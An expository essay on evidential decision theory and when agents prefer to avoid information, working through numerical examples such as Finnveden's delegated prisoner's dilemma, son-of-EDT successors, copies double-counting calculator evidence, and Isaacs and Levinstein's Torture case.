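Finnveden introduces the idea with a case in which nobody learns anything. Alice and Bob each appoint an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, where each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. They can each choose either a defect-bot, which always keeps its dollar, or an agent Finnveden calls UEDT, for "updateless EDT". UEDT uses the prior beliefs of whoever deployed it to work out how well things go given that it pays and given that it doesn't, then chooses the better option.

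Alice thinks that two UEDTs would almost certainly do the same thing. She gives Bob a 50% chance of deploying one, and she thinks her own choice between the candidates is no evidence about what he deploys or what his agent will do. Finnveden stipulates these beliefs, but they are not hard to imagine, since Alice and Bob might think very differently and happen to order from the same manufacturer.

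If Alice deploys a UEDT, it will pay. It reasons that if it pays and Bob has a UEDT too, Bob's will almost certainly pay, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. If it keeps its dollar, Bob's UEDT will almost certainly do the same, and a defect-bot never pays, so keeping the dollar is worth about $0.

Alice agrees that deploying the UEDT is worth $4 to her. But she values the defect-bot at 0.5 × $10 = $5, because a UEDT on Bob's side will pay regardless of what she has deployed. So she deploys the defect-bot and saves the dollar.

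| | Alice's side pays | Alice's side keeps its dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Value given what the UEDT does | $4 | $0 |
| Value given which agent Alice deploys | $4 | $5 |

The two rows differ only in what to expect if Alice's side keeps its dollar. If a UEDT kept its dollar, that would be evidence that other UEDTs keep theirs too, since they reason alike. A defect-bot always keeps its dollar, so its choice is no evidence about what others do.

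Alice would deploy a UEDT if she thought her choice was strong enough evidence about Bob's. If she gave him a 60% chance of deploying a UEDT when she did and a 40% chance when she didn't, the UEDT would be worth 0.6 × $10 − $1 = $5 and the defect-bot 0.4 × $10 = $4. In general, she does better with the UEDT if her estimate of the chance that Bob deploys one is more than 10 percentage points higher when she does too. The choice of what to deploy is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who each treat the other's choice as independent, as Alice does in the original case, will both deploy defect-bots and get nothing, although two UEDTs would have earned them $9 each.

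Finnveden adds that deploying a UEDT would be much better if each side could see what the other had deployed. Alice's defect-bot would then get nothing, because Bob's UEDT would see that it had nothing to gain by paying. A UEDT could pay when it faced another UEDT and otherwise keep its dollar, which would be worth 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 to Alice. The no-prediction assumption rules this out, and Alice's preference for the defect-bot depends on that assumption.

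### The report that Dora has read

Finnveden doesn't give a numerical example in which information changes the successor, but one is easy to construct. This afternoon Alice will be able to pay $1 to send $10 to Dora, a stranger, and Dora will be able to do the same for her. Neither will see what the other does before choosing. This morning Alice can read a free report that will help her later self with an unrelated investment, and she expects that help to be worth v dollars. The report also contains a long argument about sending money to strangers, and its readers tend to decide such questions by working through that argument. Dora read it last week for her job. People who haven't read it decide on quite different grounds, so at present nothing Alice does is evidence about Dora.

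Suppose Alice reads it. Her later self then decides much as Dora does, and gives Dora a 90% chance of paying if she herself pays and a 40% chance if she doesn't. Paying is worth 0.9 × $10 − $1 = $8 and keeping the dollar is worth 0.4 × $10 = $4, so as an EDT agent she pays.

In the morning, Alice can foresee all this. She is practically certain that she will pay if she reads the report, because she knows that she follows EDT. She therefore expects Dora to pay with 90% probability, whether or not Alice reads the report, because Dora has already read it. If Alice declines the report, she keeps her dollar and can expect 0.9 × $10 = $9. If she reads it, she can expect $9 − $1 + v = $8 + v. She will therefore decline the report unless it is worth more than $1 to her, and if it is worth nothing, she will pay up to $1 to avoid it.

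Alice does, in a sense, count her own foreseeable cooperation as evidence that Dora will cooperate, because knowing how the argument affects its readers is part of why she is so confident in Dora. But she has that knowledge before she chooses whether to read the report, and it favours neither option. To give her a reason to read it, Dora's payment would have to be more likely if Alice read it than if she didn't. As things stand, her reading it would only add a second person who pays.

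Alice should be less pessimistic about Dora if she declines the report and keeps her dollar than if she reads it and keeps her dollar. A reader who keeps her dollar has worked through the argument and not acted on it, which suggests that Dora may not act on it either. If Alice never reads the report, keeping her dollar is no evidence of how persuasive the argument is. So she can expect $9 after declining, while a reader who keeps her dollar can expect only $4, before counting the investment.

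This case violates a different assumption of Good's theorem than Viewcomb does. In Viewcomb, the agent's choice of boxes was evidence about what she would see if she looked. In Dora's case, the contents of the report can be the same whatever Alice does, but the likely outcome of the same act depends on whether Alice has read it. Given that Alice keeps her dollar, Dora is 90% likely to pay if Alice hasn't read the report and 40% likely if she has. Good's proof works only if these two probabilities are equal. A CDT agent in Alice's position would read the report whenever v was more than zero, because her later self would keep the dollar either way.

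The example doesn't require Alice to be selfish. She may give generously to causes she cares about, as long as Dora's $10 isn't among them. The amount doesn't have to be trivial either. If the report had a thousand readers and her later self would consider the same exchange with each of them, Alice would read it only if it were worth more than $1,000.

The result depends on Dora already having the report. Let d be the amount by which Alice's reading the report raises the probability that Dora pays. Alice prefers to read it if v + $10 × d is more than $1. If Dora were also deciding this morning whether to read it, and for similar reasons, d might well exceed 0.1. Alice would then want to read the report even if it were worth nothing to her as an investor.

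### Whose correlations count

Alice would most like to read the report and have her later self keep the dollar, an outcome she values at $9 + v. Her later self won't keep the dollar if she is an ordinary EDT agent, but will if she is son-of-EDT, the successor Alice would choose if she could design one freely.

The reason applies to more than one report. Suppose a successor will be able to pay a cost c, and that someone else can give Alice's side a benefit b. Before the successor exists, Alice compares

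Value of a successor that pays = b × P(the other side pays | Alice deploys one that pays) − c

Value of a successor that doesn't = b × P(the other side pays | Alice deploys one that doesn't)

The first is larger when b times the difference between the two probabilities is larger than c. That difference is Alice's perceived influence when she chooses her successor. The comparison doesn't depend on what the successor's later act will be evidence for. Finnveden concludes that son-of-EDT will try to benefit those its parent was correlated with when she chose it, and will have no interest in cooperating because of correlations it acquires afterwards.

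This can make son-of-EDT more generous as well as less. Suppose Erin reasons about which successor to choose much as Alice does, so Erin is 60 percentage points more likely to deploy an agent that pays if Alice does. But their agents have entirely different designs, and what one agent does is no evidence about what the other does. With Finnveden's stakes, Alice expects to gain 0.6 × $10 − $1 = $5 by deploying an agent that pays Erin's. Son-of-EDT would therefore pay Erin's agent, though it would give nothing to Bob's. A UEDT agent would refuse to pay Erin's, because its own act is no evidence that Erin's agent will pay.

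So son-of-EDT is not the same as updateless EDT, though they are easy to confuse because they behave alike in some cases. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses one such case, called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100, but only if she would have paid the $10 on heads. An updateless agent pays, but an updateful EDT agent who has seen heads refuses, because paying gains her nothing. An EDT agent who could design her successor before the toss would want it to pay, because this is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 to her on average. Son-of-EDT therefore behaves like an updateless agent here, because Omega's prediction depends on what she builds.

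In the dilemma with Bob, nobody predicts anything, and an updateless successor does what Alice considers the wrong thing even though it uses her prior beliefs. Nothing it has learned since she deployed it contributes to this. She thinks it goes wrong because it considers what its own act is evidence for, rather than what her choice of successor was evidence for.

| Kind of successor | Whose act it treats as evidence about others | Beliefs it uses |
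|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT | Its own | Alice's prior, updated on everything it has learned |
| Updateless EDT | Its own | Alice's prior |
| Son-of-EDT | Alice's choice of successor | Alice's prior, updated on some of what it has learned |

The entry for son-of-EDT is "some" because, on Finnveden's account, son-of-EDT will want to learn more about whom Alice was correlated with but must not update on which successor she chose. Once it is certain that she deployed an agent that pays, it assigns the alternative a probability of zero and can no longer calculate her perceived influence.

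*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* instead distinguishes son-of-EDT from updateless decision theory (UDT) by when the agent makes its commitments. Under the strongest form of UDT, an agent keeps every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible moment, even before it existed, when it knew nothing about the world. Son-of-EDT comes from using EDT to choose a policy, given what the parent knows when she chooses. The post considers this a more sensible starting point but still not a safe one, since an agent that could modify itself from the moment of its creation would also commit itself in ignorance. It adds that because EDT agents want to modify themselves, they might do so in increasingly obscure ways and end up with a policy that nobody can understand, rather than a clean theory.

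An updateful parent has another reason to be wary of an updateless successor. According to *Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, such a successor's prior "never washes out", so its beliefs never really merge with those of the people who built it. In counterfactual mugging, for example, someone who has already seen heads and then builds an updateless agent will see it pay $10 for the sake of a world she knows isn't hers. This problem concerns out-of-date beliefs and would disappear if parent and successor knew the same things, but the problem Finnveden describes would remain.

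### Is one case enough?

Finnveden argues for his claim about son-of-EDT from the single case of Alice and Bob, and says only that he suspects it generalizes. The case gives Alice just two candidates, but no other design could do better than both. Alice believes that Bob's side is equally likely to pay whichever agent she deploys, so any agent that sometimes pays would lose her something and gain her nothing. The same is true for any stakes, and for any number of strangers whose conduct is independent of her choice. When her choice is some evidence about theirs, the comparison between b and c above determines which design is best. For simple exchanges like these, the general claim follows quite directly from what EDT says about choosing a successor.

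It is much less obvious that a parent's correlations really differ from her successor's. Alice's deploying an agent that pays is closely related to the agent's paying, so one might think the first must be evidence for whatever the second is evidence for. Finnveden discussed this with Abram Demski in the comments on Demski's post *In defense of open minded UDT*. The post mentions a conjecture that UDT "tiles", meaning that an agent who follows it doesn't want to become a different kind of agent. Finnveden thought the conjecture was probably false, and that an updateless EDT agent wouldn't want an updateless EDT successor either. The later agent makes a different decision from the earlier one, so even under the same prior, its decision may be correlated with things that the earlier decision isn't. Letting the later agent act on those correlations is bad from the earlier agent's point of view.

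Demski answered that any proof of tiling needs assumptions, so the interesting question is when a theory tiles. He thought ruling out Finnveden's counterexample would require assuming that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces the agent to perform it. He called this a big assumption, but of a kind he had expected to need. Theorists in this area often assume that outcomes depend only on an agent's policy and not on what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls its "ritual of cognition", the particular way it arrives at the policy. Demski saw the difference between acting because of a decision made at the time and acting because of an earlier self-modification as a difference of ritual. He didn't think the counterexample seriously damaged the spirit of UDT.

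Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably defeat his counterexample, but he wouldn't want to rely on it in practice. In his example, a person decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and a thousand years later the AI, now a superintelligence, decides whether to take it. He expected the person's decision to correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's decision mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski replied that he regards such theorems as sanity checks. They show that a theory behaves well in easy cases, and in other cases one can check that its behaviour is at least somewhat reasonable. If UDT failed to tile without the assumption but UDT agents still chose their successors sensibly, he would count that as a success. He thought UDT might well need to be generalized, but he expected the more general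 theory to still need an assumption that excludes Finnveden's case.

*Understanding Trust*, a later paper by Demski and colleagues, contains such an assumption. It offers what they call mathematical sketches of several tiling theorems. One version of UDT they study, UDT 1.0, chooses by essentially the same formula as Finnveden's UEDT. Their assumption of "fine-grained fairness" concerns an agent who can modify herself to force a certain act later. Under this assumption, modifying herself has the same expected utility as only pretending to, given that she will perform the later act anyway.

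Finnveden's numbers violate fairness. If Alice deploys an agent that is forced to keep its dollar, she can expect $5. If she only pretends to do this and actually deploys a UEDT that chooses to keep its dollar, she can expect about $0, because Bob's UEDT has then probably kept its dollar too. Fairness requires these two amounts to be equal, as they are for paying, at $4 each.

Demski and colleagues motivate the fairness assumption by saying that it would be unfair to punish an agent for being written in one programming language rather than another, and that without some such assumption the environment could simply punish tiling. Alice's case violates the assumption, but nobody punishes her for how her successor thinks, since neither Bob nor his agent can see it. She therefore lacks the legitimate complaint about her circumstances that the name "fairness" suggests. The $5 gap comes entirely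 from what she believes her own choices are evidence for, and those beliefs seem reasonable if she and Bob are unlike each other and their agents are alike. So the theorem and the counterexample are compatible, and which of them applies depends on how far the correlations of parent and successor diverge. They might diverge a great deal over a thousand years of redesign, but would usually stay much the same between an ordinary person's morning and afternoon, unless what she learned in between changed how she made the decision, as the report does for Alice.

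Even if Alice's case satisfied fine-grained fairness, she could still have reason to decline the report. Under that assumption, reading the report and binding herself to keep the dollar would be worth only $4 + v to her, the same as reading it and freely keeping the dollar. Reading and paying is worth $8 + v, so she would not want to bind herself. But declining the report only ensures that she never faces the decision as a reader, without forcing her later self to do anything, so it is still worth $9 to her. She will therefore decline the report if it is worth less than $1.

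## Copies of the agent who act on the same evidence

Alice declined the report because it would have led her later self to give money to a stranger. That can't happen if everyone whose choices correlate with hers wants exactly what she wants. But even people who share the same values, reason the same way and update without error can do worse as a group if they look at evidence than if they don't. The simplest examples involve copies of one agent, each of whom sees her own piece of evidence about the same question.

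### Counting the evidence twice

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) quotes Paul Christiano, who illustrates the problem with a bet on arithmetic. An agent gives a mathematical statement X a 50% chance of being true. She checks it on a calculator that corrupts 1% of its answers at random, and it displays "true". Christiano thinks she should clearly bet like someone who is 99% sure. But suppose the universe contains many copies of her with the same kind of calculator and the same bet, and she cares about their winnings as much as her own. If she updates and follows EDT, she will bet as if she were about 99.99% sure.

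To see why, suppose there are only a hundred copies of Alice, each with a calculator that is right 90% of the time. If X is true, 90 calculators will show "true" and 10 will show "false". If X is false, the numbers are reversed. Each copy can accept a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $20 if it isn't. They all start out 50% confident in X and want to maximize the group's total winnings.

Take a copy whose display reads "true". Her confidence in X rises to 90%. If she were alone, she would refuse the bet, which would be worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $20 = −$1.10. But she isn't alone, and if she accepts, that is evidence that every copy who sees "true" accepts. If X is true, 90 copies will then win $1 each. If X is false, only 10 copies will lose $20 each. So she values accepting at

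0.9 × $90 − 0.1 × $200 = $81 − $20 = $61

and she accepts, as do all the others who see "true". The copies who see "false" refuse.

Before anyone looks, X is 50% likely, so the same plan is worth 0.5 × $90 − 0.5 × $200 = −$55. If nobody looks, all hundred copies will refuse the bet and the group will break even. Each copy can foresee this, and she treats her own decision about looking as evidence of what the others will decide. She therefore prefers not to look, and will pay up to 55 cents to avoid looking if she expects the others to pay too.

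People say that EDT with updating double counts because the agent uses the evidence from the displays twice. First, seeing "true" makes X nine times as likely to be true as false. Then, when she counts the copies who will act as she does, there are nine times as many if X is true as if it is false. She is therefore willing to risk up to $81 (9 × 9) to win $1, whereas before seeing the display she would want the group to risk at most $9.

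The copies have a reason to avoid looking only when the possible loss is between $9 and $81. If the loss were $5, accepting the bet on seeing "true" would be worth $45 − $25 = $20 beforehand, and they would all want to look. If the loss were $100, they would refuse the bet whatever the displays showed, so looking would make no difference.

Good's theorem fails here for a different reason than in Newcomb's problem. Alice's choice is no evidence about what her own display will read, which is equally likely to be "true" or "false" whatever she does. But the proof also assumes that she can choose the best act for each signal separately. Consider what one copy expects the whole group to win, depending on her own display:

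| | Her display reads "true" | Her display reads "false" | Average before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy who sees "true" accepts | $61 | −$171 | −$55 |
| Nobody accepts | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If her display reads "false", X is only 10% likely, and the copies who have seen "true" are probably losing money by accepting. She can't stop them, because she isn't one of them. If her display reads "true", she has ruled out the case where it reads "false", so that case no longer counts against accepting. But her choice to accept on "true" was evidence about what the other copies would do whichever way her display read.

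This problem disappears if each copy can bet on whatever her own display reads. If they all do so, 90 win $1 and 10 lose $20 whether or not X is true, so counting copies doesn't favour either possibility. Together they would be certain to lose $110, so they refuse. They would accept only if the possible loss were less than $9, which is also the right limit beforehand.

Finnveden's classification covers the original case, since the copies are correlated agents with the same values. But Finnveden's explanation, that such agents acquire reasons to benefit strangers, doesn't apply here, because no outsider gains anything from the calculators and nobody observes or predicts anyone else's bet. Instead, the copies are too eager to bet once they have looked.

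### Which beliefs avoid the double count

A selfish copy would refuse the bet, since on her own she expects to lose $1.10. An impartial copy can also avoid the problem if she holds a suitable view about self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is. The standard puzzle about such belief is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. The question is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Halfers answer one half, because she was certain to wake at some point and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders answer one third, because in repeated trials only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

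DiGiovanni distinguishes three general rules for such cases. They disagree about what a copy learns when she sees "true":

| Rule | What changes the odds between two possible worlds | Probability of X after "true" | Value of accepting under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) | How many observers in each have her evidence | 90% | $61 |
| Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), counting all observers | What share of the observers in each have her evidence | 90% | $61 |
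| SSA with a minimal reference class | Only whether anyone in each has her evidence | 50% | −$55 |

The minimal rule solves the problem. Somebody sees "true" whether X is true or false, so a copy who sees it can't rule out either possibility. Her credence in X therefore stays at 50%, and she counts the copies once and refuses. The drawback is that consulting a calculator that is right nine times out of ten leaves her as unsure about X as she was before.

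She could instead keep her 90% and give up EDT. A CDT agent considers only the effects of her own bet, values it at −$1.10 and refuses. But the minimal rule would cause trouble for her. If she used it and the possible loss were only $5, she would value the bet at 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $5 = −$2 and refuse it, although everyone would have wanted her to accept.

So each decision theory seems to need a different rule about belief. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* for games in which a single player forgets things. They pair EDT with a generalized form of halving and CDT with a generalized form of thirding. Under either pairing, the strategy that is best beforehand is an equilibrium, meaning that the player never wants to depart from it during the game. Conitzer (2017) shows in *Can rational choice guide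 us to correct de se beliefs?* that when payoffs add up across decisions, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her expected winnings as judged beforehand, whereas a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't.

However, a meaningless serial number can bring back the double count that pairing EDT with halving avoids. Suppose each calculator displays its serial number, so that one copy sees "true, number 37". Under the minimal rule, she now discards every possible world in which number 37 reads "false". That leaves X 90% likely, because number 37 is usually right. If she thinks that copies with other serial numbers will decide as she does, which seems reasonable, accepting is worth $61 to her again.

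*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) uses rooms of different colours in the same way. It constructs a series of bets that an EDT agent, whether a halfer or a thirder, accepts one by one although together they are certain to cost her 2. A version with two agents who share a bank account gives the same result without memory loss.

### Is the second count a mistake?

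Christiano concludes that an EDT agent shouldn't update on her observations at all before she calculates expected utility. DiGiovanni thinks this concedes too much, and defends the copy who sees "true", updates and accepts. In DiGiovanni's view, this copy takes account of two separate facts: how likely X is, given what she has seen, and how many agents her choice is evidence about. Both bear on how much money the group will make, so she has no reason to ignore either.

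The obvious objection to taking the bet is that Alice will foreseeably lose money. DiGiovanni replies that the foreseen loss gives her a reason to refuse only if she is choosing before she looks. If she can bind herself at that point, then under EDT she should commit to refusing the bet. Otherwise, she will choose after seeing that the display reads "true", when she has no reason to give weight to possibilities she knows didn't come about, however likely they once seemed.

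DiGiovanni also objects to judging rules about belief by the bets they lead to. The double count affects only agents who follow EDT and care about their copies. If that were a reason to stay at 50%, Alice's confidence in an arithmetic claim would have to depend on how far she accepted EDT and how selfish she was. Someone undecided between EDT and CDT would presumably have to settle on a number in between. This seems backwards to me, even for someone who finds the bet foolish, because how likely X is has nothing to do with whether Alice cares about other people.

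The minimal rule doesn't always give good results for EDT agents either. DiGiovanni gives a tentative example with red jackets, shown here with definite stakes. God picks one of ten people at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, only the chosen person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Anyone in red can accept a deal that pays her $5 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. Suppose one of the ten cares only about her own money and finds herself in red. Under the minimal rule, her probability for heads stays at 50%, since somebody was bound to be in red, so she values the deal at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2 and accepts. Before the jackets were handed out, she had a 5% chance of getting the $5 and a 50% chance of losing $1, so planning to accept was worth −$0.25. If she updated by SIA, she would give heads a probability of 1 in 11 and refuse.

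DiGiovanni's defence applies to the choice Alice makes after looking, and doesn't give her any more reason to look. If she can't commit in advance, she still expects the group to lose $55 by looking. Someone who accepts the defence should therefore say that Alice is right to pay not to see the display, and that she would also be right to take the bet if she happened to see it. Wells's Eva is in much the same position with her light.

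### Paying to spoil a warning light

The copies avoid the calculators because of the bets they would go on to make. The agent has no such reason in Torture, the example that Isaacs and Levinstein use against EDT. Captors abduct John and toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each round. If the coin landed heads, each flash has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red. If it landed tails, these chances are reversed.

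Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is certain to be red. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and must decide whether to pay.

If John doesn't pay, he thinks there is a 90% chance that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, he can infer that he also pays in the other round if he sees red there. The two lights must then be red and red, or green and red. If both are red, only the first is informative, and the chance of torture is 90%. If the first is green and the second red, they cancel out, and the chance is 50%. John can't tell which sequence he is in, so if he pays, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. That is better than 90%, and he cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so under EDT he should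 pay.

This reasoning depends on a view about self-locating belief. According to what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, evidence about one's own place in the world should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like. On this view, John learns only one thing about the world, that he sees red at least once. The probability of that is 59% whether he pays or not, because rigging the device can only add a second red light to a first. The chance of torture is then about 84% in either case, so John keeps his dollar.

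Isaacs and Levinstein accept that their original argument fails if the thesis is true. They note that most specialists think it is false and that it has a strange consequence. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with the series green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is then certain to see both colours whichever way the coin landed, so the thesis implies that he learns nothing about his fate from the lights.

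They also offer a variant that doesn't depend on the thesis. A second fair coin determines whether the light is bright in the first round and dim in the second, or the reverse. John can no longer have the same experience twice, so when he sees a dim red light he learns something about the world, namely that it contains a dim red light. The chance of torture is now 0.867 if he pays on red and 0.9 if he doesn't. One can check these figures by imagining 2,000 prisoners, 1,000 of whom the captors will torture:

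| | See dim red, later tortured | See dim red, later freed | Chance of torture given dim red |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prisoners pay on red | 945 | 145 | 0.867 |
| No prisoners pay | 900 | 100 | 0.9 |

Rigging the device creates 45 extra sightings of dim red among the prisoners who face torture and 45 among those who will go free. This makes a dim red light a less alarming sign, but the captors still torture 1,000 people. Even if John ends up paying in both rounds, the difference of about 3.3 percentage points is worth the money to him as long as he values avoiding torture at more than about $61.

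Isaacs and Levinstein add that John would rather pay on every red light than only on bright ones or only on dim ones, which appears to be a slip. If he pays only on bright red, his probability of torture when he sees dim red is also 0.867, and he keeps the dollar he would have spent now. So paying on dim red is useful to him only as a sign of what he does on bright red. The example still works, because John is certain that he treats all red lights alike, but like Conitzer's Dutch book, it relies on a correlation between choices in situations he can tell apart.

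Some philosophers regard memory loss as a failure of rationality, so they might not care what EDT recommends to people who suffer from it. Isaacs and Levinstein suggest instead giving John a twin, with both twins sure that they will choose alike. They don't spell out the details, but one way is to have a coin decide which twin sees the first light and which the second, and have the coin that settles John's fate settle his brother's too. If the first twin sees red and pays, the second is certain to see red. When John sees red, his probability of torture is again 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't. He hopes that his brother went first and, by paying, made John's light uninformative.

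### Is John an ostrich?

In 1981, Lewis compared EDT agents to ostriches, accusing them of managing the news in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but chose a poor example, because an agent can take one box without managing any news. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box because the predictor's forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends it because the agent would have wanted to bind themselves to it at the start of their life. Neither CDT nor functional decision theory recommends that John pay, since neither his act nor his decision procedure influences the coin.

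They add that "Why ain'cha rich?" now counts against EDT, since the captors torture payers exactly as often as everyone else, and payers are poorer. A defender of EDT can answer, as with the lights in Newcomb Coin Toss, that John should compare himself with people who have seen what he has seen. Among prisoners who see dim red, payers are tortured less often. But this is only because payers cause more prisoners to see red, including many who were never in danger, so the comparison is much less impressive than the same one among Wells's buyers.

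John pays only because he may be in the second round, where rigging the device does nothing because there are no more lights to come. If he knew he was in the first round, he would think torture 90% likely whether or not he paid, so he would keep his dollar. If he knew he was in the second, he would think it about 84% likely if he paid and 90% likely if he didn't, so he would pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a person with migraines who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT doesn't recommend paying the fee, since the risk of a migraine is the same either way. But a customer who receives a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee. John can't remember whether he has paid, and he can get that news by paying now.

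One defence of EDT adds a requirement of ratifiability, which permits an act only if it still looks best supposing one has decided on it. Suppose John has decided to pay on red. He can then take his other payment for granted, and failing to hand over the dollar this time would save him money without making torture any likelier. So refusing is ratifiable and paying isn't. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they are sceptical of it because it sometimes forbids every available act. For example, if a man knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will flee to, then whichever city he decides on, he will wish he had decided on the other. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that philosophers have also argued that ratifiability fails to reconcile EDT with CDT, which was its original purpose.

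An EDT agent has a further reason to hesitate over ratifiability. Once she has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem, she can assume the million is in it, and she would do better by taking both boxes. Requiring ratifiability would therefore save her from John's mistake, but it would also rule out taking one box, the recommendation for which many people accept EDT.

The tickle defence looks less promising. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that John's evidence comes from what he chooses, not from a desire he could notice first. He is certain that his choices match, however he makes them.

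According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed also defends EDT by preferring a narrow definition of "ostrich", on which an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend taking the pill, since doing so isn't evidence that everything is fantastic. John wouldn't take it either. He expects payers in his position to be safer, and given his beliefs he is correct. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the word. They need only the claim that John pays for nothing but news, which Ahmed's definition doesn't refute.

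Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, proposes a revised form of CDT on which one should welcome news that an act would make things better, but ignore news about how good things were before one acted. This explains why John should keep his dollar, since the coin has already landed. But the predictor has already filled the box in Newcomb's problem too, so a convinced one-boxer can't accept Gallow's explanation and needs another way to distinguish the two cases. According to functional decision theory, the difference is that the forecast depends on how she decides and the coin doesn't. Plain EDT can't make that distinction, which is the best reason for thinking that Torture is a more serious problem for EDT than Newcomb's problem is.

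### Why the classification leaves John out

John's case fits Finnveden's definition of avoiding information. If rigging the device were free, he would strictly prefer to do it, even though the only effect is that he may learn less from a later light. But none of the reasons in Finnveden's classification applies to him. The only decision his later self could get wrong is whether to pay again. Nobody with different values is making a similar choice. The coin determines what the captors do, regardless of how John behaves.

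In all of Finnveden's reasons, looking leads somebody to act worse. John rigs the device because doing so is evidence about a coin that landed before he entered the cell, and he doesn't think anyone will act worse if he leaves it alone. To include him, the classification would need another entry, for agents whose choice to remain ignorant is evidence that something already settled turned out well.

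## Correlated agents with different values

Unlike the copies with calculators, who all wanted the same thing, people whose choices are evidence about one another often have different goals. This gives an EDT agent another reason to avoid information. Looking may make Alice's own later choices no worse, or even improve them. But if her looking is evidence that Bob looks too, she has to consider how he will treat her once he is informed.

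### Who will have the power?

The earlier story in which either Alice or Bob comes to power, with an even chance each, is a case of this kind. Finnveden describes it without numbers, so this version adds made-up ones. Whoever comes to power next year will be able to pay $1 to give the other $3. Today each can sign a binding promise to make that payment, and neither will see whether the other has signed. Before deciding, each can look at a free document that names the winner.

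If Alice looks and finds her own name, she won't sign, because Bob will have nothing to give her in return. If she finds Bob's name, her promise will never cost her anything, so it doesn't matter whether she signs. Suppose that both will sign if they don't look. Alice's expected winnings are then:

| | Bob doesn't look | Bob looks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't look | 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1 | −0.5 × $1 = −$0.50 |
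| Alice looks | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which staying ignorant plays the part of staying silent. Whatever Bob does, Alice is 50 cents better off if she looks, so a CDT agent who faced these figures would look. (If a CDT agent could also refuse to sign without having looked, she would refuse, and the document would then be no use to her.)

An EDT agent has to consider what her looking is evidence for. Let p be her probability that Bob stays ignorant given that she stays ignorant, and q her probability that he stays ignorant given that she looks.

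Not looking = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $0.50 = $1.50 × p − $0.50

Looking = q × $1.50 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1.50 × q

Her perceived influence d(B|A) is p − q, so not looking is better when $1.50 × d(B|A) is more than $0.50, that is, when d(B|A) is more than one third. If d(B|A) is 0.6, not looking is worth $0.40 more to her than looking, so she would pay up to $0.40 to keep the document closed. The threshold for signing is also one third, as it is for any exchange of $3 gifts that cost $1 each to give.

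In Viewcomb and in Dora's case, Alice had reason to fear what her later self would do. Here her later self acts in her interest, since looking saves her $1 whenever she wins. The problem comes entirely from Bob, whose later self will save $1 in the same way. Looking need not make Alice any less like Bob. She could still be certain that he would do exactly what she does if he were in her place, but he can't repay her without power.

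She can safely learn a little about her prospects. Suppose an opinion poll puts her chance of power at r, and her perceived influence stays at 0.6. Signing then costs her r × $1 on average and gains her 0.6 × (1 − r) × $3, so it is worthwhile as long as r is below about 64%. She would still sign if the poll put her chance at 60%, but not at 70%.

### Why Bob needs the same reason

Alice's ignorance is evidence about Bob's only if he would stay ignorant for a similar reason. Finnveden thinks this restricts the whole category of cases. If Alice declines to look because she would like Bob to decline, then her choice is evidence about his only so far as he too is trying to influence someone whose looking would hurt him. That person may be Alice, or may be a third party who hopes to influence somebody else. But Finnveden thinks the chain must eventually lead back to Alice's own decision about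 looking, since otherwise her situation is too unlike the others' for her to influence them on purpose. (Elsewhere he allows that an infinite line of agents might do instead of a closed loop.)

So Alice's looking has to be bad for somebody who matters to the chain. Suppose instead that Bob tends to be generous to Alice, but will be less so if he opens a certain letter. Alice also has a letter, containing gardening advice that affects nobody else. She wants Bob to leave his letter sealed, and wonders whether to leave hers sealed as evidence that he will. This fails because Bob doesn't care whether anyone else opens a letter, so he has no reason to keep his own sealed in the hope that others will do the same. Alice's leaving her letter sealed is therefore no evidence about what Bob will do.

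Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, defends cooperation with similar strangers but accepts a general rule that supports Finnveden's condition: if you do something only for a particular reason, doing it gives you no evidence about people who don't know or care about that reason. For example, someone who bandages her wounded right arm learns at most something about how people treat their wounds, not that people are likely to bandage their right arms.

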